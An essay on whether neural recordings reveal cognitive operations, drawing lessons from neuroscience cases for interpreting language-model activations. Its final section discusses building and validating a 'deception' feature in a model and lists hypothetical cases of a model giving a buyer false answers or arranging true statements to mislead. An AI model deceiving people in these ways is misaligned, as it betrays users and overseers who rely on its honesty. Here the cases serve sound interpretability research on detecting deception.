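# Whether neural recordings can reveal cognitive operations, and what this means for reading the internal activations of neural networks

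## From a recording to a claim about thinking

Neuroscientists study thinking partly by recording nerve cells while an animal or a person does a task. They describe some of what they find in psychological terms, saying for example that certain cells remember a location or decide where to look. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial neural networks, now work in much the same way. They record the numbers a network computes on the way to an output, and some conclude that the network plans, believes or deceives. In both fields, the recording contains only electrical events or numbers. Researchers infer the psychological description from it in several steps, any of which can fail.

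People in both fields have noticed the resemblance. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscience has already had to deal with. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the same history for questions that anyone making a claim about an internal mechanism has to answer.

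### What researchers record

The most direct recordings of a brain pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. An experimenter places a fine wire in the tissue and logs the time of each pulse. In people, this is done only where doctors already need electrodes, most often to find the source of epileptic seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes bundles of eight recording wires, each 40 micrometres wide, in the hippocampus and amygdala of such patients. Each wire picks up several neurons near its tip, so software has to sort the pulses by shape to assign them to individual cells. A fair amount of interpretation therefore comes before any psychological claim. In one example, a wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. About 1% came from a cell that fired for a picture of the Taj Mahal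 and stayed nearly silent for every other picture, and this response was not visible in the unsorted record.

Newer probes record many neurons at once. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded between 54 and 203 neurons simultaneously in monkeys. The gain is more than a matter of numbers. A neuron gives a different train of spikes each time the same stimulus appears, so physiologists usually line up many repetitions and average them, and the average wipes out whatever varied from one trial to the next. With a hundred cells recorded together, a researcher can average across cells instead and follow a single trial:

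s(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + wₙrₙ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the firing rate of cell i at time t, and the researcher chooses the weights wᵢ. Steinemann and colleagues chose them in three ways and got similar traces each time, which is some evidence that the choice of weights did not produce the result.

Functional MRI covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. Each point in the image also pools a block of tissue containing a great many neurons. Rey and colleagues write that non-invasive methods of this sort give "very limited and indirect information" about neural processes.

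An artificial network needs no electrode. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers, often several thousand. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's list separately. Neither of them replaces the list. They add to it, so if h is the list on entering a layer, the layer computes

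h′ = h + (the outputs of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (the output of the feed-forward block, given h′)

and passes h″ on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes along the way for a given input.

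A single activation often has no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they treat as one meaningful unit. The examples in He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) range from an edge detector in a vision model to the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers compute the same weighted sum as above, using activations instead of firing rates.

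### What the psychological word adds

A recording might show a neuron's firing rate climbing for half a second before a monkey moves its eyes. Anyone who says the neuron was accumulating evidence is going beyond a description of the activity and claiming that the monkey had a problem to solve, that the climb was a step in solving it, and that the same step would occur on trials nobody has run.

The usual way to sort these commitments comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. Its goal, which Marr called the computational level, is addition. Its algorithm might work on decimal numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying whenever a sum reaches ten, but other algorithms for addition work on binary or Roman numerals. The physical implementation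 of any of these algorithms could use cogs or silicon.

A recording measures the physical level. Saying that a system "accumulates" or "plans" is mostly a claim about its algorithm, and it presupposes something about its goal. The goal level is easy to skip. For deception in AI systems, He and colleagues list questions that belong at that level, such as what "lying" would formally mean for such a system and when a model could be capable of it at all. They observe that most interpretability work has studied physical circuits instead. Vilas and colleagues similarly criticize researchers in both fields for finding a component that affects behaviour and calling the finding a mechanistic explanation, without specifying what operation the component performs.

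### The monkey and the dots

Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in two monkeys while the animals judged which way dots on a screen were moving. LIP is a region of cortex that receives signals from motion-sensitive visual areas and projects to structures that move the eyes. In each trial, a monkey fixed its eyes on a central point and watched dots flicker in a round window for two seconds. Some of the dots drifted in one direction while the rest appeared at random places, and the fraction that drifted is called the coherence. The monkey then waited another half second to a second until the central point disappeared, and looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion. A correct answer earned a drink.

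The experimenters searched for cells that kept firing while a monkey waited to look at the spot where a target had flashed. Each of these cells responds for one region of space, so they put one choice target inside that region and the other well outside it. They acknowledge that a cell picked this way should fire more before the monkey looks at the target in its region. The more interesting result is how the firing developed. It began to differ according to the coming choice, typically within half a second of the dots appearing, and the difference grew faster and larger when the dots' motion was strong. With the best cells, an experimenter could usually predict the monkey's choice by listening to the spikes over a loudspeaker.

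Shadlen and Newsome then tried to rule out that the cells merely respond to motion or merely command the eye movement. The firing predicted the choice even at 0% coherence, when there is no net direction of motion to respond to. The firing also depended on the strength of the motion, which should not affect a mere movement command, since a look at the left target is the same movement whether or not the dots make the answer obvious. Whether the choice was correct mattered too. At 6.4% coherence, they compared 1,239 correct choices with 587 wrong ones, averaging over 47 cells, and found that the firing predicted the choice in both groups but less well when the monkey was wrong.

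This argument by elimination rules out a purely sensory signal and a purely motor one. A mixture of the two remains possible, and the authors ask whether some cells lean more to one side. They concluded only that the firing was a neural correlate of forming a decision, and compared it to a jury's deliberation, which comes between the evidence in court and the verdict. They said explicitly that they were not placing the decision in LIP and had not tested whether LIP plays any causal part. They also pointed out that a smooth average could hide abrupt jumps at different times on different trials, which later became a separate dispute.

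Five years on the wording was stronger. The abstract of Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex*, ends with the suggestion that "LIP accumulates sensory signals" for choosing where to look. That names an algorithm, which in its simplest form is

V(t + 1) = V(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a noisy sample of the motion at time t, on average larger when coherence is higher, and V is the running total. The animal commits itself when V reaches an upper or a lower bound. Weak motion then gives slow choices and more mistakes, as it does in real monkeys. According to *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP*, the firing of these cells became key experimental support for the whole family of models built on this idea.

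If the animal keeps a running total, a brief extra pulse of motion should also affect the outcome after the pulse has ended. Steinemann and colleagues added 100-millisecond pulses to half of their trials, and the effects on choices and response times fitted accumulation. This is good evidence that the monkey accumulates motion somewhere, but weaker evidence that the climbing cells in LIP do it, which is partly why later researchers inactivated the area. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) addresses this gap by reviewing questions about LIP's computations that remain open even when its activity correlates with psychological processes.

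### A word before its time

Suppose a language model is writing a line of verse that ends in "harbour", and a feature normally active on that word is already active at the start of the line, eight words earlier. This shows that an activation preceded an output. Saying that the model planned the word is a stronger claim, and interpretability researchers have made claims of this kind about real models.

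The more mundane explanations resemble those for the monkey. The feature might reflect the text so far, which perhaps mentioned ships. It might mark a general rise in the probability of "harbour" as the next word, with no bearing on the words in between. Or nothing later in the network might depend on it. However, the experimenters chose the LIP cells by how they fired before eye movements, whereas the feature was named after the texts on which somebody had seen it active.

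### The steps in between

Hu and colleagues set out five principles and a sixth, about measurement, on which the other five depend. Each concerns a point where researchers tend to slip from one claim to a stronger one.

The measurement principle exists because results vary with the method. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another and watches the output, and the result can depend on how the researcher corrupted the input and scored the change. Under the first numbered principle, researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, because a cell or a feature may be what the method happens to find rather than the level at which the system is organised. In prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still recover task variables from the population after leaving out every individually selective neuron.

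The second principle is that information can be present without later processing using it. The third is that showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does. For example, when experimenters suddenly silence a song area in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same area, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupted downstream circuits, so the breakdown was poor evidence of what the area itself does.

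The fourth principle concerns how the jobs fit together. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that prepare a movement during a delay. When experimenters silenced a motor planning area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to its normal trajectory afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. This suggests that the two halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other, which no recording of one half alone would have revealed.

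In the standard dot task, a monkey uses a single eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a study of LIP, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to report these with separate eye movements and recorded 3,566 neurons over 31 sessions. Largely different groups of neurons signaled when the monkey had decided and what it had decided. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the "what" signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" signal. They interpret this as a transfer of information between the groups, but a common source that reached one group sooner would produce much the same recordings. Under either explanation, "deciding" had referred to two processes that a different task can separate.

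Under the fifth principle, researchers identify what stays the same across conditions and copies of a system, then reconsider the unit of explanation. In language models, a circuit's algorithm can persist through training and across model sizes even when the components that carry it out change.

Put to the two cases, the questions look like this:

| Step | The monkey | The language model |
|---|---|---|
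| Measurement | Does the climb survive without averaging over trials? | Does the early feature appear with another method of finding features? |
| Unit of explanation | Single cells, or a pattern across the population? | One feature, or many components together? |
| Use | Does the choice depend on LIP's signal? | Do the intervening words depend on the early feature? |
| Role | Does LIP add up evidence, or hold a total computed elsewhere? | Does the feature set a target, or only favour a topic? |
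| Organisation | How do motion areas, LIP and eye-movement areas interact? | Which heads and layers carry the feature's effect to the final word? |
| Invariance | Does the account hold for other tasks and animals? | Does it hold for other verses and other models? |

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify precisely what they want to explain, but their principles start from a phenomenon that already has a name. They leave open whether "deciding" or "planning" was the right name for it, and what makes a state about motion or about a harbour.

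### Access to brains and to networks

Vilas and colleagues locate the difference between the two fields at the physical level, because brains are opaque and a network is a "more accessible virtual substrate". This difference in access is very large. The LIP account relies on cells that respond to the choice target opposite the recorded side of the brain, and Steinemann and colleagues report roughly 9 to 34 of these cells in each of their eight sessions. They are a tiny sample of the area, and the probe's position determined which ones the experimenters recorded. The recording also leaves out most of the wiring between those cells and the rest of the brain.

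Anyone with a network's weights can read all of them, along with every activation for any input. Experiments can also be repeated more exactly in a network than in an animal. Shadlen and Newsome typically collected 15 trials per condition in 1996, and the monkey was never in the same state twice. A network with fixed weights computes the same activations from the same input each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The software draws the next token at random from the probabilities, but a researcher can fix that draw. The researcher can therefore run an input, change one activation, run it again, and attribute every later difference to the change. A laboratory with enough computing power can also retrain the network from a different random starting point and save copies at every stage.

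All of this requires access to the model's weights. A researcher who can only send text to a company's model and read the replies has less evidence about its internal activity than a physiologist with one electrode has about a brain's.

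## The charge of begging the question

An argument begs the question (*petitio principii*) when it uses its conclusion as one of its premises. Such an argument can be logically valid and still give no reason to believe its conclusion, as in "The accused is guilty, so the accused is guilty." Critics who bring this charge against neuroscience object that researchers assumed the psychological part of their conclusion before they recorded from any cell. These critics rarely doubt that the cell fired as reported.

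### The premise that no recording tests

In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key whenever a face appears, unless a stop signal follows in time. Psychologists use the task to measure "response inhibition", the capacity to intercept an action that a stimulus has already prompted, and they have run versions of it with infants, monkeys, rats and sheep. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, treat it as a textbook case of matching a task to a capacity. Suppose an experimenter records from a monkey during the task, finds a cell that fires more when the stop signal appears, and announces an inhibition neuron. Written out, the reasoning is:

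1. Trials with a stop signal require response inhibition, and trials without one do not.
2. The cell fires more on trials with a stop signal.
3. A cell that fires more when an operation is required takes part in that operation.
4. Therefore the cell takes part in response inhibition.

The recording bears only on the second line. The third is a general rule for inferring the work done from the activity, and it has separate problems. The charge of begging the question concerns the first line, which the experimenter adopted when sorting the trials. Nothing the electrode records can change that sorting. If the cell had fired equally on both kinds of trial, the experimenter would have tried another cell rather than conclude that monkeys don't inhibit.

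But the first line is open to doubt, because a stop trial also contains an extra stimulus, which the monkey has to notice and connect with keeping still. Francken and colleagues call the assumptions that lead from the stimulus through the capacity to the behaviour a "task model". In the usual model for this task, a "go" process races a "stop" process. When the stop signal comes later, the go process finishes first more often, and the subject makes more errors. Researchers use the errors to estimate how long stopping takes, and they interpret a short time as good inhibition. The errors rise as the model predicts, which is some support for a race between two processes. It is much weaker support for some researchers' view that the stopping process is the same capacity that leads people to go home after two glasses of wine.

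Francken and colleagues argue that to justify the choice of task fully, researchers would need evidence that the capacity is at work which doesn't come from performance on the task itself. They rarely have such evidence. Agreement with a second task counts as confirmation only if both tasks measure the same thing. In the Simon task, for example, people must press a left-hand button for some stimuli that appear on the right, which slows them down, supposedly because they have to suppress the natural response. But the task could equally involve decision making or response selection. Researchers could check whether both tasks engage the same neural mechanism, but that would be circular, because they used the tasks to help identify the mechanism.

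"The cell takes part in response inhibition" contains two claims, that the monkey inhibits responses and that this cell has something to do with it. The first claim is already assumed in the first line, but the second is not, and the recording could have provided evidence against it. So the charge is fair when somebody presents the recording as the discovery of an operation, and mostly unfair when the aim was to locate an operation that everyone involved already accepted. The problem lies in reports that locate an operation and then claim to have discovered it, which they do in several ways.

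### When the brain signal becomes the definition

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action, such as grasping, and when it watches somebody else perform it. Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues, who discovered them, proposed that observers understand an action by matching the sight of it to their own motor plan for it. Steinhorst and Funke examine three versions of this proposal in *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (2014).

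In this debate, "understanding" had a narrow meaning that at first made no reference to neurons. Someone understands a friend's reach for an apple if she recognises it as a grasp, can tell it from other movements, and can use the information to organise her own next actions. An experimenter can test this by watching behaviour. For instance, rhesus monkeys can't throw, but they respond correctly to a throwing action. This counted against the first version, which held that the observer needs a motor plan for the very movement it sees.

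The second version replaced movements with goals, and some good evidence supported it. Two macaques learned to grasp things with ordinary pliers and with reversed pliers, which require the opposite hand movements. The cells fired in the same way with both tools, so their firing followed the outcome of the action rather than the movement of the hand. However, people understand that a dog is barking even though brain scans show no activity in their mirror areas when they watch one bark. Rizzolatti and his colleague Corrado Sinigaglia granted that matching goals was not necessary for understanding. They then distinguished "visual labelling" of an action from understanding it "from the inside", which requires the observer's own motor knowledge. They held that only the second was real understanding.

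After this revision, no case of understanding without mirror activity can count against the theory, because any such case is visual labelling by definition. Steinhorst and Funke call the reasoning tautological. They also point out that the experiments were supposed to relate mirror activity to understanding but measured only the activity. Researchers inferred from the cells' firing that the monkey had understood.

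The charge of begging the question fits the revised theory better than the earlier ones. "Mirror activity indicates understanding" isn't a tautology as long as understanding is still defined by behaviour. It would be false if monkeys with active mirror neurons couldn't tell a grasp from a push. The single-cell experiments didn't test that claim, which is a less serious fault than making it untestable. Even the claim about understanding "from the inside" could become testable if its defenders specified what a saxophonist watching another saxophonist can do that an ordinary listener can't, such as predict the next fingering or notice a slip.

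In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, György Buzsáki (2020) recalls a similar case involving the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus. His teacher Endre Grastyán held that in cats it accompanied orienting towards a stimulus, while Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, held that it accompanied voluntary movement. Buzsáki and others kept presenting examples of animals that showed theta without moving, and each time the answer was that the animal was "planning" to move. Planning might have been the right description. But if nobody can tell whether a rat is planning to move except by its theta, then theta has become the definition of planning and the dispute can't end.

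### Reading the label back

Even a researcher who separates an operation from its neural sign can beg the question by assuming that the experiment measures that operation. Buzsáki gives the example of an imaginary study of "greediness", in which volunteers lie in a scanner and follow instructions designed to make them greedy, and activity changes in three places. If one of these is the prefrontal cortex, the result would be taken to confirm that this region serves complex behaviour. If all three lie deep below the cortex, the result would be considered surprising and even more publishable. Buzsáki writes that the study shows only that three sites changed when the subjects followed a particular set of instructions. Their heart rate or breathing may have changed too.

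Better controls could account for heart rate, but they couldn't answer a colleague who says that the task measured selfishness, stinginess or acquisitiveness rather than greed. If two labels divide the trials into the same two groups, every comparison between the groups comes out the same under both labels, whatever the recording device and however many trials there are. The data can't support "greed" over "stinginess" until someone finds a trial that would be classified differently under the two labels.

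In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and adjust when the rule changes. According to *How to build a cognitive ontology*, an article on how to classify cognitive capacities, some researchers use this task to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind, and others use it to measure task-switching. The same scan could therefore appear as the neural basis of working memory in one paper and of task-switching in another. Researchers also use the name "working memory" for what quite different tasks measure. In a digit-span test people recall a list of digits, whereas in an n-back test they must keep updating what they hold in memory.

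Buzsáki thinks many terms in neuroscience serve as both the thing to be explained and the explanation. For example, people are said to remember because they have memory, and to have memory because they remember. Adding a brain scan to this circular explanation can make it look like progress.

### Words that move from the animal to the cell

The neurologist John Krakauer objects to the language neuroscientists use to report their results. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, he points out that motor cortex is heavily involved in movement, but nobody would say that it is moving. People are less careful with cognitive words. They say an animal is deciding or understanding, and then use the same verb for its cells. Krakauer considers "representation" the worst case because researchers use it for both the psychology and the physiology.

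"Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (2017) criticizes what it calls filler verbs. An experimenter finds that a cell's firing correlates with a choice, and writes that the firing "underlies" or "regulates" the choice. The verb suggests a mechanism, but the evidence is only a correlation. This is a fault of reporting, and the experiment itself can still be sound. The reasoning becomes circular when another laboratory sees the "decision neuron" firing in a different task and takes this as a sign that the animal is making a decision there too.

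The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker make a more radical complaint than the one about vocabulary. They argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain, let alone a cell, thinks or remembers. Those words apply to whole people and animals, and Bennett and Hacker call applying them to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. *Explaining How the Mind Works* (Trigg and Kalish, 2011) quotes and defends their formula, "it is I who think, not my brain". On this view, people know what thinking is because they can competently use a language in which persons make statements, keep promises and correct one another, and a brain does none of these things. Trigg and Kalish describe how the person drops out when "Tom is thinking" becomes "a mental event is taking place" and then "a neurological event is taking place". The last sentence sounds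 like an explanation of the first. Krakauer gives a more concrete example. A patient whose spinal cord is severed will still pull back a foot when someone pricks it, but the patient feels no pain, and it would be odd to say that the foot does.

One reply is that the fallacy is easy to fix. Trigg and Kalish distinguish what thinking is from what has to happen in a body for a person to think. They accept calling brain events "cognitive" because these events enable people to remember and perceive. So a physiologist who has written that a cell remembers a location can instead write that the cell's firing enables the monkey to remember it. This wording avoids the fallacy, but it makes a causal claim, which needs more than a correlation to support it.

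In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend the practice of assigning functions to a system's parts. They were responding to the neuroscientist Romain Brette, who had argued that "coding" is the wrong concept for explaining cognition, partly because it assumes that separate parts have separate functions. Barack and Jaegle argue that taking a system apart and asking what each piece contributes is an essential tool for building models of the brain, and that rejecting it means attacking explanation in cognitive neuroscience as a whole.

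This seems right about functions. Philosophers don't object to saying that a wheel in a mechanical cash register carries the one. But it doesn't follow that every psychological verb can name a function. "Adds", "stores" and "compares" describe what a wheel or a cell can do without the rest of the machine or animal. "Promises" and "deceives" describe dealings between agents, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a single component to do either. Bennett and Hacker's objection is therefore stronger the further a claim moves from arithmetic towards social life.

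The mereological fallacy and begging the question are separate faults. A writer can follow Bennett and Hacker's grammar, reporting that a cell enables the monkey to inhibit its responses, and still assume that the monkey was inhibiting them.

### A circle that fresh data can fix

Neuroscientists also use the word "circular" for a statistical error that is easy to confuse with begging the question. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warn in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that the assumptions built into an analysis can distort its results and even create spurious effects. In the best-known form, called double dipping, researchers select cells because they show an effect and then use the same data to measure it.

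If an experimenter records 1,000 cells that each have the same true average firing rate in two conditions, noise will still make the measured rates differ. Suppose these chance differences have a standard deviation of one spike per second. An experimenter who keeps the 50 cells with the largest differences in favour of the first condition will find that they fire about two spikes per second faster in that condition on average. This apparent preference comes entirely from the selection, and it disappears when the experimenter records the same 50 cells on new trials.

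New trials do nothing for the inhibition neuron. The experimenter would sort them by the same rule, the cell would again fire more when the stop signal appeared, and the result would replicate as often as anyone liked. Statistical circularity produces an effect that isn't there. With a circular label the effect is real and its name is in doubt. (Krakauer, confusingly, also says "double dipping" when he means using the same psychological word for the animal and its neurons.)

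Some other bad arguments in neuroscience aren't circular. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, defines a fallacious argument as one that seems valid but isn't. In one of his examples, a paper reported that more cells died after a brain injury if the animal lacked a certain protein, and concluded that the protein protects neurons. That doesn't follow, just as activity in a region that responds to fear doesn't establish that someone is afraid. The premises of these arguments may all be true, but the inference from them is faulty. The inhibition neuron argument is different because a critic can accept every step and still refuse to grant the first premise.

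### Getting out of the circle

Researchers could answer such a critic if they had evidence for the label from a source other than the recording, and if the recording could have counted against their claim.

The experiments on monkeys that judged moving dots do fairly well on both counts. The monkeys' responses to extra pulses of motion would have let someone who knew nothing about the parietal cortex infer a running total, so "accumulation" wasn't just a name for a climbing firing rate. The recordings could also have contradicted the theory, if the cells had fired at a constant rate until the eye movement or if their firing hadn't varied with the strength of the motion. "Decision" had weaker support, because the task with two separate eye movements split it into two processes.

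Recordings can help experimenters choose between psychological theories if they design the conditions for it. Henson (2006) calls this forward inference. The experimenter looks for two conditions that differ in some cognitive process according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the two conditions produce distinct patterns of brain activity, that is evidence for the first theory. Henson's example is recognition memory. According to single-process theories, people recognise a face or a word by a single signal that varies in strength. According to dual-process theories, recollecting an encounter differs in kind from a sense of familiarity. Behaviour alone had not settled the matter. The experimenter does not have to assume that recollection is a separate process, because the experiment tests whether it is.

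Forward inference also assumes that one process would not produce two distinct patterns just by running at different strengths. This assumption might be wrong if, for example, some regions respond only to strong memories. But it is a fairly specific assumption about the brain, and other experiments can test it. It is much harder to check the assumption that a task measures the process it is named after.

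Krakauer's remedy is to study behaviour first. He thinks researchers should work out what the animal is trying to achieve, then find an algorithm that predicts its behaviour in detail, and only then look for neural correlates. For example, an animal might locate a sound using spatial or temporal differences in what reaches its ears. Once researchers know these options, they can use recordings to find out which the animal uses. In Krakauer's studies of learning, the algorithm includes a learning rate and a retention factor, which he can estimate from behaviour before recording any neurons.

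This order of work sometimes changes the label itself. Patients with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and many researchers took the slowness for a fault in the control of movement, perhaps a way of staying accurate. Krakauer, Pietro Mazzoni and Anna Hristova tested this with a behavioural experiment on how people choose the speed of a reach. They concluded that the patients could move faster without losing accuracy, and that they moved slowly because of an implicit lack of motivation to move faster. A researcher who had recorded the patients' brain activity during slow movements and labelled it "impaired motor control" would have had no reason to suspect this. Mausfeld's *On some unwarranted tacit assumptions in cognitive neuroscience* (2012) makes the same case for vision, quoting the physiologist Horace Barlow that "physiologists need to be told what the visual system does" before they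 can find out how it does it.

But behavioural evidence comes from tasks, and the original problem was how to describe a task correctly. Francken and colleagues accept that scientists cannot fully escape this circle, but deny that this is fatal. They compare it with the measurement of temperature, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang has studied. Checking that the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the true temperature, which requires a thermometer. People made progress anyway by starting with what felt hot and cold and building instruments that roughly agreed with their sensations. They came to trust the instruments where the two conflicted, as when the same water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, and then used later instruments to correct earlier ones. Francken and colleagues expect categories of cognition to improve in the same gradual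 way, with scientists judging a whole system of concepts rather than one concept at a time.

The study of memory shows signs of this. Neurologists found that local brain damage could impair some memory tasks and spare others, which helped them distinguish memory for facts and events from other kinds. Psychologists had used both learning a list of words and recalling one's childhood as tests of remembering, but scans showed that the two engage partly different regions. In each case, researchers used the original label to guide their work and then had to revise it.

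But repeated correction doesn't always lead to agreement. For half a century, researchers have proposed correlates for the theta rhythm, including attention, perception, working memory and movement, and by Buzsáki's account hundreds of experiments failed to produce a term that most researchers would accept. The people who measured temperature could tell how much they disagreed because their instruments gave numbers, but two laboratories that propose "attention" and "voluntary movement" have no such measure of their disagreement.

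### Brain first or mind first

Buzsáki concluded from the theta affair that neuroscientists should begin with patterns of activity in the brain and develop a new vocabulary of behaviour from them. He argued that neuroscience had instead taken its vocabulary from philosophy and psychology and looked for a place in the brain for every word, with no reason to expect a match. The standard anatomical map of the cortex has 52 areas, and researchers have tried to locate functions such as humour, love, religious belief and moral judgment. Buzsáki wrote up the argument in 2001 for a journal that rejected it. He published the text unchanged 19 years later, when most of the reviewers were in favour.

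His paper includes a suggestion for measuring how badly a label fits. Suppose a cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the animal is in one corner of a box, and researchers say that it signals position. They can try to predict the cell's spikes from the rat's position. If they have recorded enough of its neighbours, they can also try to predict the spikes from the activity of those other cells. Then

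error of the label = (success of predicting from the other cells) − (success of predicting from the behaviour)

If only position affects the cells, the two predictions should be about equally good and the error small. If smells or past experience also affect them, the neighbours will predict the spikes better than position does. This improves on arguing over words because it gives a number that doesn't depend on the researcher's confidence in the label. But the number shows only that the label leaves something out. To learn what, researchers would have to try other descriptions of the behaviour, which the formula can't supply. The formula also couldn't have distinguished greed from stinginess, because both would get exactly the same score.

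Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) published their reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, beside Buzsáki's paper. They agree that much research linking mind and brain is poor, and describe themselves as crankier about it than he is. However, they think he is attacking everyday words and ignoring the work psychologists have done to replace them. Their best example is language. Researchers who study how people understand speech work with units such as the syllable and the distinctive feature (a property such as voicing, which separates "b" from "p"), rather than looking for "language" in the brain. These units already had support from comparisons between languages, from children learning to speak and from patients with brain injuries before physiologists looked for neural activity that corresponds to syllables.

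The rest of Poeppel and Adolfi's reply considers brain-first research in practice. Barn owls locate prey in the dark by sound, and a cluster of cells in the bird's brainstem receives signals through fibres of systematically different lengths, which delay them by different amounts. A scientist asking how owls locate sounds would be led to these cells. Starting from the cells and asking what they are for is much less natural, because hardly anyone would have thought of measuring the delays without sound localisation in mind. Poeppel and Adolfi find the same dependence on prior ideas about function in Buzsáki's own work. Buzsáki describes the physiology of sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, in careful detail, and then explains them as a mechanism for searching memories and exploring the animal's options. Poeppel and Adolfi call this an "implementation sandwich",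 with a layer of physiology between two layers of psychology. They seem to mean this more as a description of how discovery works than as an accusation.

On theta, though, their reply is unconvincing. Attention, working memory and the orienting response were terms from scientific psychology, with tasks and measurements attached, yet they failed to settle the question, just as everyday words might have. Buzsáki's account of the problem is stronger than his proposed solution. In a later conversation with Poeppel, Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel*, he describes the brain as organising itself into a large repertoire of ready-made patterns while it interacts with the world. If that is right, psychology may have no word for some of these patterns, but someone will still have to find out what an animal does with them.

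Francken and colleagues argue more generally that brain data alone can't settle which cognitive categories are right. To say whether two tasks use the same mechanism, a scientist has to choose how much detail to include, because two mechanisms can differ in their particular cells but share an overall arrangement. Nothing in the tissue shows which level of detail is correct. The scientist also has to separate the parts of a mechanism from its background conditions, such as the blood supply. Both choices depend on some idea of what the mechanism is for, which is a question about capacities. Brain data can still give scientists reason to revise a category, but only in combination with these choices.

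*How to build a cognitive ontology* tries to avoid this problem by sorting tasks instead of mechanisms. A researcher would collect all the tasks that people have used to study working memory and group them in several ways, for instance by their history, by the brain activity they produce and by experts' judgments of similarity. The researcher would then weight these groupings to suit the purpose at hand, test the result, and name the groups only at the end. In a hypothetical example, "working memory" splits into maintaining information and manipulating it. The method for setting the weights still has to be worked out. The proposal is also meant to avoid presupposing any list of cognitive capacities, but it collects its tasks by searching for papers about one. It could therefore split the old category, but would have trouble identifying tasks from other literatures that belonged there.

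### A feature named "deception"

Krakauer remarks in his interview that language models have given psychologists and neuroscientists a new creature to study. The old problem comes with it. Suppose a researcher writes 200 prompts that should make a model deceive someone and 200 that should make it answer honestly, and records the activations at some layer. The simplest way to get a feature out of these is to subtract one average from the other:

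v = (average activation on "deceptive" prompts) − (average activation on "honest" prompts)

The researcher then scores the activation for any new text by taking a weighted sum of its entries, with the numbers in v as the weights. A high score means the activation is more like those in the deceptive group, and the researcher reports that the model is deceiving.

The subtraction will produce a direction whatever the labels are, even if the researcher sorted the prompts by tossing a coin. This is the statistical problem again, and testing the direction on new prompts solves it, because a direction from random labels will fail on them. But if the new prompts come from the same researcher with the same idea of deception, success shows only that the direction picks up something that distinguishes that researcher's two sets of prompts. The deceptive prompts might mention secrets more often, contain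 more explicit instructions to lie, or lead to more false statements.

To do better, the researcher needs cases that these descriptions would sort differently:

| Case | Deception | Falsehood | Talk of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a buyer a false answer that it contradicts when nothing is at stake, and nobody has mentioned lying | high | high | low |
| The model makes an honest mistake | low | high | low |
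| The model arranges true statements so as to mislead | high | low | low |
| The model accurately summarises a story about a swindler | low | low | high |

Each column gives the score to expect if the direction tracks the property named in its heading. No two columns are the same, so the activations could provide evidence against "deception", which another 400 prompts of the original kind could not. This is Henson's forward inference applied to a network. It still requires a behavioural test to sort the cases, but this is easier with an artificial network than with a monkey. A researcher can put the same question to the same model repeatedly, with and without a reason to mislead, and the model will carry no memory from one run to the next. A model might still contradict itself because the wording changed rather than because it had a reason to mislead, so the researcher would want to vary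 the wording separately. Varying the prompts also can't settle whether "deception" requires an intention, so researchers have to decide that themselves.

Psychological categories can enter the analysis even when features are found without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a limited set of features, and its training uses no such categories, so a researcher's idea of deception plays no part in making a feature. The word "deception" is applied later, when a person or another model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and names it. At that stage, the name is a summary of those texts. A feature that is active on texts about deception would get the same name as one that is active when the model deceives. If the feature later becomes active while the model is negotiating, anyone who concludes that the model is deceiving the other party is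 therefore treating the name as evidence.

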